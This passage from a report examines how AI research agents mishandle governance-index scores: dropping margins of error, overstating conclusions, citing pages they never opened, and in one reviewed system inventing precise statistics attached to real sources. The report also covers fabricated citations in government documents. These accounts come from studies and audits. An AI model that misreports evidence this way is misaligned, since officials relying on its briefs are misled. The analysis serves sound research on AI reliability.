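The rounding rule is also too loose because it rounds both numbers. With whole-number rounding, a model could write "6.4 percent" when the reference value is 5.7 and still get a check mark, since both round to 6. The effect is worse on the WGI scale, where 0.40 and –0.40 both round to zero, so a sentence that turned Country A's above-average score into a below-average one would pass. Comparing the written number with the rounded reference value (v = round(v*)) would remove this flaw. The publisher should also set the policy, as Solatorio suggests it could, because a model that names its own rule in the tag might choose a lenient one.

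A policy that is too strict can instead flag acceptable figures. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database returned a growth rate of 5.69201612823412 and the model wrote 5.69. Under the exact rule, the interface flagged this ordinary rounding as a possible error. The model also called the figure "projected", although nothing in the database's response indicated that it was, and the protocol has no check for that word.

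The same gap affects country names and years. If a model writes "Country B scored 0.40" but attaches Country A's identifier, the number still gets its check mark because it matches Country A's record. A reader who checks the source details could find the mistake, since they would show Country A. Solatorio's sample code keeps the country, date, value and indicator for this purpose but leaves out the edition, so a reader couldn't use these details to tell an old WGI score from a revised one.

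The protocol also depends on the model tagging its numbers. Solatorio reports that early experiments achieved "reasonable" tagging with prompts or light training, but gives no figure. A model that tagged only half of its numbers would leave the other half unmarked, including correct ones, and users might learn to ignore the difference between marked and unmarked numbers. The protocol doesn't yet cover numbers that the model calculates, such as the gap between two scores. Solatorio proposes having the verifier repeat the calculation.

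For governance indices, the most serious limit is that a sentence can be false even when its numbers are correct. "Country A (0.40) is ahead of Country B (0.10) on control of corruption" could carry two check marks, one for each score, although the lead is well within the margin of error. The marks might even make matters worse, because readers could think the comparison had been checked as well as the scores.

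### A rule that would require the margin

The protocol could be extended to deal with part of this by a rule that is not in Solatorio's paper and that nobody has tested. The rule would add two fields to each claim record, the standard error (SE) and the edition, and impose three conditions.

1. A governance score gets a check mark only if it passes the existing policy and the interface shows its margin of error and edition next to it.
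2. If a sentence contains scores for two countries from the same edition and dimension, the verifier divides the gap by √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If the result is below 1.64, the interface adds "difference not significant at 90 percent".
3. If the two scores come from different editions, the interface flags both.

Under the first condition, the reader would see "0.40 ± 0.49, 2025 edition" instead of "0.40". The interface should insert the margin, since it already has the record and the model might forget or miscopy it. Plain text is also more likely than a symbol with details behind it to be preserved when the official pastes the answer into a brief. For scores on the 0–100 scale, the record should hold the published range, so that nobody combines a score on one scale with a standard error from the other.

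The second condition would catch the comparison above, where the result is only about 0.7. It automates a judgment that the index's makers, Kaufmann and Kraay, already ask of readers in their methodology paper, which discusses how to use the margins of error when comparing countries and years. The test would be somewhat too cautious for two countries scored from the same sources, because it ignores the errors they share.

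Some false comparisons would still get through. "Country A is cleaner than Country B" contains no number to tag, and checking a claim that one country "has overtaken" another also requires scores from an earlier year. Catching these errors would require a second check of the wording, probably by a language model, which would be less certain than a simple comparison of numbers. The rule also wouldn't catch an argument that uses a score as evidence of something it doesn't measure.

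### Making official data readable by AI

Such a rule works only if the publisher supplies the margin and the edition with the score. The IMF and the World Bank both want publishers to make their data easier for AI systems to use. Tebrake and colleagues ask statistical agencies to open their databases to structured queries, describe each series in richer metadata, and strengthen the rules for managing data. *From open data to AI-ready data*, by the World Bank's chief statistician and three colleagues, calls for much the same under the headings of systems, data quality and governance. It recommends search by meaning as well as by keyword, SDMX for exchanging data, and MCP for connecting agents.

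The IMF team also hopes to build a "Global Trusted Data Commons", which it describes, in a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, as a comprehensive index of official statistics for AI. The commons is still a plan, but at a conference in 2025 the organizations that sponsor SDMX committed to working toward it and to testing the necessary technology and governance. A common index could help an agent find the World Bank's current page before someone else's old copy, but it could also list more series with similar names, and the agent would still have to pick one.

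Of these proposals, richer metadata has the best evidence behind it, because Necula's short cards nearly doubled the share of correct answers. But those cards explained codes and units, and a governance score also needs its margin of error and warnings. If the margin of error is in a separate series and the warnings are in a separate document, an agent can follow every recommendation and still receive a score of 0.40 with neither. The World Bank could fix this more easily than most publishers, because it both produces the WGI and runs the server that delivers the data to agents. The server could return the standard error and edition with every WGI score by default.

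That would not reach the copies on other sites. In a paper for the UN Statistical Commission, the World Bank warned that open licenses let third parties republish and transform official data without detailed metadata. The 2023 DBnomics copy kept the standard errors as separate series, but its scores predate the World Bank's recalculation. An agent that queries that copy correctly will get an outdated score, and a verifier that uses the same copy as its reference will mark it as verified.

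## How margins of error and caveats drop out of a draft

A brief can report Country A's score of 0.40 correctly but omit its margin of error of 0.49. The margin can disappear at three points, and each needs a different remedy.

| Where the margin disappears | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't contain it | A news article gives only the score | Publishers show the margin wherever they show the score, or the agent goes to the dataset |
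| The agent doesn't retrieve it | The agent requests the estimate but not the standard error | The tool returns both by default, or the agent has to open the full page |
| The agent has it and leaves it out | Both numbers are in the agent's input, but the draft has only the score | Better instructions, training, or a check of the draft |

The finished brief looks the same in all three cases, so finding the cause requires a log of what the agent retrieved. If 0.49 isn't in the log, telling the agent to mention uncertainty won't help much, because it can only add a vague warning or make up a margin.

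### Sources without the caveat

In its July 2026 article, the OECD argues that AI tools add steps between a statistical office and its users, and that a reference period, a revision footnote or the notes on method can get lost along the way. For a WGI score, those would be the year it describes, the note on the 2025 recalculation and the explanation of the margin of error. The OECD didn't measure how often this happens. It recommends that statistical offices monitor how their figures are reworded downstream, which would provide that data.

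Some caveats disappear earlier, when an author condenses a long text into a short one. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) tests this on research articles. Paywalls often limit language models to the abstract, which could make them overconfident if abstracts state results more strongly than the articles do. Thelwall gave the full text of about 34,000 articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each article's abstract, discussion and conclusion stated the main result.

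In six of the eight journals, claims were weakest in the discussion section. In the other two, which cover the humanities and the social sciences, claims were about equally strong in all three sections. Most research on governance is social science, so this problem may be small for an agent that reads abstracts about corruption or democracy.

The study is also limited to one model, one publisher and the roughly 14,100 articles that received all three ratings. Some of the others had no separate discussion or conclusion to rate. The model rated all three sections in a single answer, so it may have relied partly on a general expectation that discussions are cautious. Thelwall didn't compare the ratings with human ones because the question was how a language model would read the text. The model never wrote a summary, so the study doesn't show that reading only abstracts makes summaries overconfident.

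Abstracts may also be getting bolder. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8 percent less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The drop is consistent with researchers using the models to write, but it doesn't prove that the models caused it.

An index's press release has to be short and get attention, so it probably leads with scores, ranks and the countries that moved most, and leaves the standard errors in a spreadsheet. Journalists then copy the press release, and an agent's search finds their articles. This is an inference from research articles and their press releases. Nobody appears to have compared index press releases with their datasets.

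Press releases about research can leave out the limits of a finding. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* announced that models produce inaccurate conclusions "in up to 73 per cent of the cases". In the study it describes, 73 percent was the result for one model with one prompt on 100 medical abstracts, and it counted conclusions broader than the original, which are not necessarily inaccurate. An agent that read only the press release would unknowingly repeat the exaggeration.

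### Pages the agent cites but doesn't open

An agent may never read the caveats in a source it cites. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined the logs of two agents that each wrote 65 research reports. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. In about two-thirds of the reports, the agent opened no pages.

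Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 90 words. An excerpt that short can include Country A's score but leave out the margin of error, which may be in another column, and the warning about comparisons, which may be on another page. A structured query can also miss both if it retrieves only the estimate.

### Caveats the agent reads and leaves out

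The most detailed evidence on omission comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models (4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles). The texts came from leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*. The models received the text to summarize, so a missing source or a failed search can't explain the results.

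Two researchers coded each original and each summary for three kinds of broad conclusion. The first is a generic, which makes a claim about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most", such as "statins reduce heart attacks". The second is a result stated in the present tense, because "the treatment is effective" is a broader claim than "the treatment was effective". The third is a recommendation, such as "doctors should prescribe the treatment". A text with any of these counted as generalized.

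The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, had a generalized conclusion. The simple prompt asked only for a summary. The systematic prompt told the model to work step by step, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
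| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee's headline range for the three worst models is 26 to 73 percent. They calculated it by subtracting the 20 generalized originals from the number of generalized summaries. The low end is DeepSeek with the simple prompt (46 − 20), and the high end is Llama with the accuracy prompt (93 − 20). Claude models' summaries stayed closest to the originals and didn't differ significantly from the abstracts.

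Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to produce generalized conclusions, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Across the models, it multiplied the odds of such a conclusion by 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.1 to 3.3. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they didn't test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds by about three-quarters.

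Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the 100 full articles with summaries by human experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The human summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized, while the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds exaggerate the difference when an outcome is common. For example, the odds for Llama's summaries of abstracts were 39 times those for the original abstracts, but the share of generalized texts was only about four and a half times as high, at 89 percent compared with 20 percent. The human summaries are also a demanding comparison, since specialists write them for other specialists.

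The coding measures grammar, so it counts some harmless changes. DeepSeek's statement that bariatric surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers counted as broader than the original's "was associated", although few readers would act differently because of the change in tense. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader claims were true.

All three changes could easily occur in a governance brief. "Country A scored 0.40 in 2024" could become "Country A controls corruption well", which drops the year and turns a measurement into a general claim. That could then become "the ministry should shift its support to Country A". But the study didn't cover margins of error, and a model might treat a number in parentheses differently from a verb tense.

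Limited evidence suggests that some kinds of caveat last longer than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos mainly lost conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty held up better. A stated range is a very formal caveat, so it may be more likely to survive than an aside.

A model may also be able to assess a confidence interval and still not do so. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave Claude 4.5 models a source that reported a 95 percent interval of 74.97 to 75.03 percent for a sample of 2,400 accounts. When the models judged the source alone, they rejected the interval as far too narrow, and Opus 4.5 calculated the correct one, about 73.3 to 76.7 percent. When the same models had to combine several sources, they called that source statistically robust. An agent might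 similarly explain Country A's margin correctly when asked about it but ignore it while drafting, which is a good reason to make the check a separate step.

### What has changed with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's study with 2026 models. The most similar later study is by Singha Roy and colleagues, who call the problem "smoothing", meaning that a report's conclusion is firmer or broader than its cited documents, taken together, support. For each conclusion, their program collects passages that support it and passages that limit or contradict it. A language model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and a conclusion that scores 3 or more counts as materially overstated.

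All seven systems overstated at least a fifth of their conclusions on every set of questions. On the largest set, the share was 29 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, about half for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. These shares may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of the automated judge's "overstated" labels. Still, they suggest the problem persists. Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to prefer Claude also seems dated in light of these results, although the two studies measured different things.

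The agent overstated more when it was asked which of two options was better, because it dropped qualifications to justify a choice. An official who asks whether to move support from Country B to Country A is asking this kind of question.

Singha Roy and colleagues then tested two remedies on 61 questions, separately and together. One gave the agents the full text of the documents they had cited, and the other added instructions to match each claim to its evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially overstated.

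| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Full documents or instructions alone did little for Luna, but together they removed more than half of the overstated conclusions for both agents. This is the best evidence that failed retrieval and omission need separate remedies. The full documents supply the missing caveats, and the instructions get the agent to use them. The instructions helped, unlike the 2025 accuracy prompt, perhaps because they were more specific or because newer models follow instructions better.

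The agent may not need whole documents, either. In another test, Singha Roy and colleagues had agents revise their reports using only the passages their program had extracted, which made up a tenth to a fifth of the text. The reports' quality scores rose at least as much as with the full documents. For a governance score, the equivalent would be a short record with the estimate, the standard error, the edition and one or two warnings.

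Some newer models make the opposite mistake and add caveats that the text doesn't support. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. From GPT-5.5 on, revisions by OpenAI's models had clearly more unsupported qualifications than the originals. GPT-6 Astra added the most. Its revisions of paragraphs that analyzed results had 1.3 such qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, the models added none.

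Two PhD students checked 60 of the added qualifications, most of them GPT-6 Astra's, against the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. GPT-6 Astra also withdrew some of the papers' claims, mostly with good reason. The models saw only one paragraph, so the test doesn't show what they would do with a full dataset.

An agent with this habit might write that "these scores alone do not establish that Country A is better governed" and still omit the 0.49. That sentence would be equally true whether the gap was 0.30 or 3, so the official learns nothing from it about this comparison. Counting cautious phrases is therefore a poor way to check a brief.

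How confident a model sounds can also depend on which labels it is offered. Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026), in *CalBrief*, had three models label the support for 96 research conclusions as moderate or weak, the two labels that human annotators had used. When the models could also choose "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", they became much more cautious, and their agreement with the annotators fell from 0.53 to 0.22 (1 is perfect agreement). Part of this drop was unavoidable, because the annotators' labels never included the two new options. Still, the result is a reason to calculate the probability that one country is ahead rather than let the model choose a word for it.

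### Three versions of one sentence

For Country A and Country B, the scores and margins from the earlier example give these versions.

| Version | Sentence in the brief |
|---|---|
| Bare | Country A has overtaken Country B on control of corruption. |
| With intervals | Country A scored 0.40 (90 percent range –0.09 to 0.89) on control of corruption, and Country B scored 0.10 (–0.39 to 0.59). |
| With a probability | Country A is probably ahead of Country B on control of corruption (76 percent chance). |

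The version with intervals is the easiest to check against the World Bank's data, and it does not rank the countries. But the official has to make the comparison, and many readers will wrongly take overlapping ranges to mean that the countries are equal.

The probability is what the official wants to know. It assumes independent errors, so the agent should write "about 76 percent" or "roughly three in four", never 75.9. A brief could give the probability in its text and the intervals in a table for anyone who wants to check.

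"Overtaken" is harder to justify than "ahead", because it also means that Country B used to be ahead. Suppose B led by 0.30 the previous year, with the same margins. The chance that B was really ahead then is also 76 percent. If the errors in the two years are independent, the chance that both statements are true is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58 percent. Errors in the sources tend to carry over from year to year, and if they carried over exactly, the chance would be about 52 percent. Both figures are too close to even odds for the claim to belong in a brief, even with "probably" in front of it.

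### How readers respond, and whether there is room

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that readers often remember the main number and ignore the confidence interval, and recommends presenting uncertainty in a form that is hard to ignore. This is advice, not an experimental result. If the advice is right, it favors the version with a probability, because readers can skip a range in parentheses more easily than the word "probably" in the middle of the claim.

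In an experiment on verbal caveats, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, each worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). They also collected 100 sets of ratings from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek. Averaged over people and models, past-tense and hedged wording both made a result seem to apply less widely than the generic did. On a five-point scale of credibility, past-tense wording was rated 0.05 points higher than the generic, and hedged wording 0.14 points lower.

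The participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result with a medium effect. Sixty-four percent chose "this study suggests", and only 6 percent chose a generic claim with no qualifier, which ChatGPT-5 picked 52 percent of the time. Many participants disliked "might" because it is so uninformative. These results concern medicine and psychology and don't show how an official would react to "76 percent", but they suggest that a writer loses little credibility by stating a specific limit, such as the year or the source, and more by being vague.

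A brief has to be short, and the official reading it doesn't want a statistics lesson, so it makes sense to cut redundant caveats. In a small test by Liao and colleagues, four readers found GPT-6 Astra's heavily qualified paragraphs harder to read than its polished ones (5.05 against 5.75 on a seven-point scale) and understood the content no better.

But the probability version is only five words longer than the bare one. The agent can state the edition and the confidence level once for the whole brief, and it needs a caveat only where the caveat could change the claim. In tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, adding the instructions to web search made reports at most about 10 percent longer. Most of the extra length came from giving the agents full documents. If the gap between two countries is too small to support a conclusion, the agent can delete the comparison, which leaves room for evidence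 that bears on the decision.

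## Whether the cited source supports the figure

A brief that gives Country A's score as 0.40 will normally have a link after the number. The number doesn't always come from the linked page, though many readers will assume it does. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment by van Dort and Heuss on a model that answers from retrieved passages. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. An agent could therefore produce 0.40 from memory and then attach a plausible World Bank link.

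### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose the brief's sentence is "Country A scored 0.40 on control of corruption in 2024."

| Failure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | The link leads to an address that the agent made up | Open the link |
| The page lacks the figure | The link leads to the WGI home page | Look for 0.40 on the page |
| The page has the figure for another country or year | The page gives 0.40 as Country A's score for 2019 | Read the row and column labels |
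| The page repeats the figure from elsewhere | The link leads to a news article that quotes the World Bank | Trace the article's own source |

Most audits would count a citation to an article that repeats the World Bank's figure as correct, because the article contains the figure. But the article may be out of date, and if the brief cites both the article and the World Bank, a single measurement looks like two.

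### Citation precision and citation recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited pages together. It does not measure a model's recall of figures from training. The table applies both measures to an invented paragraph of five statements.

| Statement | Cited pages | Supporting citations | Supported? |
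|---|---|---|---|
| Country A scored 0.40 in 2024. | World Bank data page, and a news article quoting it | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Country B scored 0.10 in 2024. | World Bank data page | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| Country C scored –0.20 in 2024. | A page that gives –0.20 for 2019 | 0 of 1 | No |
| Five sources cover Country A. | An address that never existed | 0 of 1 | No |
| Country A set up an anti-corruption agency in 2022. | None | None | No |

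Three of the five citations support their statements, so citation precision is 60 percent. Two of the five statements have full support, so citation recall is 40 percent.

If the agent deleted the two bad links, precision would rise to 100 percent, but citation recall would stay at 40 percent because the paragraph would be no better supported. Without the news article, precision would fall to 50 percent, even though the article adds no new evidence. Neither measure shows whether a statement is true. Country A may well have set up its agency in 2022, but the reader has no way to check.

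### Audits of commercial agents

A 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences that early AI search tools generated. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that about 30 percent of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported when it used web search.

Invented links now seem to be the smaller part of the problem. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and agents, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, had no copy of it. Between 3 and 13 percent of links met that definition, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

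In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that only 1 to 2 percent of the cited links were invented. Invented links are also the easiest failure to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of links that didn't work fell below 1 percent for each model.

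A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the statement that cited it. A language model made the last two judgments. The table shows results for four of the models.

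| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always lead to a relevant page, but that page supports the statement it is cited for less than half the time. A quick check of the links could therefore make a report look more reliable than it is.

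The last column may be too pessimistic. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences without citations, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. These models are now several releases old, and newer ones may do better.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on an agent's tool calls, such as searches. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models mix up facts when combining too many sources. Another possible reason is that longer searches lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. An agent that needs only Country A's score has little reason to keep searching once it has the World Bank's figure.

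Error rates also depend heavily on the questions and the method. Two 2026 audits of AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, found very different rates. Xu and Iqbal (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split summaries on trending topics into 98,020 small claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11 percent of them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined medical summaries and found no support for 53 percent of the statements with a checkable citation. The topics, the automated judges and the units they judged all differed, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often a cited source would fail to support a governance score.

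Sometimes an agent finds the right page and doesn't cite it. Amani and colleagues found that only 30 to 46 percent of claims had support in the citation directly after them. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent had support only in search results that the answer did not cite. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in anything the agent had found. An automated judge rated these unsupported claims the least accurate, at 2.84 out of 5 for ChatGPT, compared with 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation directly after them.

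### The right number from the wrong row

Searching the cited page for the number is a poor way to check an index score, because a table contains so many scores. In a single year, the WGI has about 200 estimates for control of corruption. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, there is about an even chance that some country's score rounds to 0.40, so an agent that invented that score for Country A would pass the check about half the time. The check is even weaker for the CPI, which gives 182 countries whole-number scores, because nearly every number in the middle of the scale belongs to at least one country.

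Alfaqeeh and colleagues found this weakness in a related task, in which AI agents ran experiments and wrote papers about them. They traced 256 numbers from 18 papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers.

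Their own checker also compares the words around a number with the description of the result it might have come from. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of its 85 approvals. But it approved only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the rest were also traceable. A failed check is therefore a reason to review the number, not proof that it is wrong. A language model given the same evidence recognized more of the correct numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

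The check should be easier for a governance score, because every value in the World Bank's data has a country and year label. A program can compare that label with the sentence reporting the score, a step that Proof-Carrying Numbers leaves out.

### Where the errors enter

Audits of finished reports can't show how a bad citation got into them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) looks inside three open-source research systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter agent that writes the chapters.

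Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 research questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question, or 110 to 200 sentences for each agent in the table below. They dropped sentences that needed no citation. GPT-5 mini compared each remaining sentence with the material the agent had received, so a mistake that an agent accurately repeated from an earlier agent did not count as its error. The errors were of four types.

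| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The notes give Country A 0.40, and the agent writes 0.44 |
| Reliance on uncited input | The notes give 0.40 without a source, and the agent uses it anyway |
| Uncited output | The notes cite the World Bank, and the agent drops the citation |
| Insufficient citations | The agent compares A and B using two pages but cites only one |

The searchers also copied short excerpts word for word. The only possible error in these was leaving out needed context. The next table shows the share of sentences or excerpts with an error.

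| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, excerpts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made the fewest errors when they handled one document at a time. MS-Agent's searcher summarized each page separately and got less than 1 percent of its sentences wrong, while AI-Q's searcher summarized all the pages from a search together and got 62 percent wrong. A comparison of Country A and Country B would therefore be safer if the agent first extracted each score from its own page.

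Citation recall for the final reports was 58.7 percent for AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit. Hirsch and colleagues traced each unsupported sentence to the part of the system where the error began. The orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6 percent in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's.

Most of AI-Q's final errors were traced to its orchestrator, even though its researcher had more than twice the orchestrator's error rate. One reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. Another is that the tracing starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first error it finds, so if both made mistakes that affected the same sentence, only the orchestrator was blamed. Better research notes could therefore still make a substantial difference.

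The kind of error also varied between systems. About 70 percent of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were missing or incomplete citations, and the rest were hallucinations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95 percent of the final errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented a precise statistic and cited a real source that didn't contain it, as if a policy brief gave a made-up score with a link to a real World Bank page.

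Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with excerpts from the cited pages. The other was an instruction to the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

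Citation recall improved by about five points, but each value has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains could be due to chance. The gain in precision from using excerpts is somewhat more convincing. Both fixes take little effort, and neither noticeably changed the quality of the reports.

The method skipped numbers in tables, where governance briefs often put their scores. It also relied on an automated judge, which agreed with human annotators on only 76 percent of 50 sentences.

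### How much of the source the model sees

Models sometimes make unsupported claims because they are given too little of the source's text. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), a small model running on a laptop wrote 63 research briefs from a fixed collection of 1,062 documents. Chaganti varied how much of each document the model was given, from 400 characters (about 60 words) to 1,500 (about 230 words). In one condition the model searched for its sources, and in the other it was given the papers that human researchers had cited on the same topic.

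| Sources | Claims supported, 400 characters | Claims supported, 1,500 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 45% | 58% |
| Right sources supplied | 37% | 58% |

More text helped in both conditions, and most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters. In Singha Roy and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6 Luna, the typical search excerpt was within that range, although a larger model may need less text. Even with 1,500 characters, the cited source did not support 42 percent of the claims that had a citation. More than half of the sentences had no citation.

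When the model saw 1,500 characters of each document, the sources it had found supported its claims as well as the right sources did. But when it had to search, it cited only about 40 percent of the papers on the human researchers' lists, however much of each document it saw. Chaganti also calls this share "citation recall", although it measures whether the model found the right sources rather than whether they supported its claims. Similarly, an outdated WGI page can support the figure and still be the wrong source.

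### False citations in government documents

False citations have appeared in official documents, but it is often unclear whether AI produced them. The clearest case is a health workforce plan that the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid the consulting firm Deloitte almost C$1.6 million to write. After journalists found that the plan cited papers that didn't exist, Deloitte acknowledged in November 2025 that it had used AI for a small number of the research citations. It denied using AI to write the plan and stood by the recommendations.

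HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) reported on September 2 that a US federal judge had blocked new requirements for teen pregnancy prevention grants. The Department of Health and Human Services had supported the requirements with studies that appeared not to exist. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* quotes the judge, Christopher Cooper, who wrote that other cited studies appeared not to support the department's claims and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

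Techdirt's headline presents the use of AI as established, but the judge was describing what the citations looked like. A missing study is equally poor evidence whether a person or an AI invented it. The order is a preliminary injunction, which applies while the lawsuit continues. The judge considered the changes "likely arbitrary and capricious" and found the government's evidence insufficient.

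AI use is also only suspected in the 2025 "MAHA Report" on children's health, which the same department led. The Washington Post found that some references appeared to be AI-generated. According to OrthoAtlanta's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*, a repost of the HealthDay story, the first version had 522 scientific footnotes. At least 21 links were dead and several cited studies didn't exist. The dead links are weak evidence of AI use because real pages also disappear, but the nonexistent studies are stronger evidence.

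Expert review doesn't reliably catch such errors either. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites a count of nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025.

None of these government cases is known to involve a governance index. Most were discovered because someone looked for a study and couldn't find it. A real World Bank page cited for the wrong year would attract much less attention, so the known cases are probably weak evidence of how common that error is.

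### A supported figure in an unsupported argument

Suppose a brief contains the sentence "Private companies in Country A rarely bribe one another, as its CPI score of 70 shows." The citation links to Transparency International's table, which gives Country A a score of 70 for the right year. The table supports the figure, but the CPI covers only the public sector, so the score isn't evidence about bribery between companies.

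Many automated audits could miss this error because they split sentences into separate claims. They would check that Country A scored 70 and that its companies rarely bribe one another. If the brief also cited a business survey that supported the second claim, both would pass, but the audit would not have checked whether the score is evidence about companies. Singha Roy and colleagues found a similar pattern, which they call "unsupported composition", in research reports. The agents combined findings that each had some support into a conclusion that the evidence had never tested.

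An agent that uses a score as evidence should therefore cite the index's definition as well as its data, and compare that definition with what its sentence is about. Here, it should drop the CPI score and rely on the business survey.

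## How much weight an index gets in the argument

Even when a brief cites the right score for the right kind of claim, it can rely on that score too much. Calling this overweighting requires a standard for the proper weight. A score should change a conclusion more if it is precise, if it is relevant to the question, and if it is independent of the evidence the agent already has. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, covers all three conditions:

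odds after the score = odds before × (chance of this score if the claim is true / chance of this score if it is false)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. An imprecise score could easily have occurred whether or not the claim is true, so its ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A precise score about a different subject also has a ratio close to 1. If the agent has already counted V-Dem's rating, it has to calculate the next score's ratio given that rating, which will be close to 1 if the two indices rely on the same experts.

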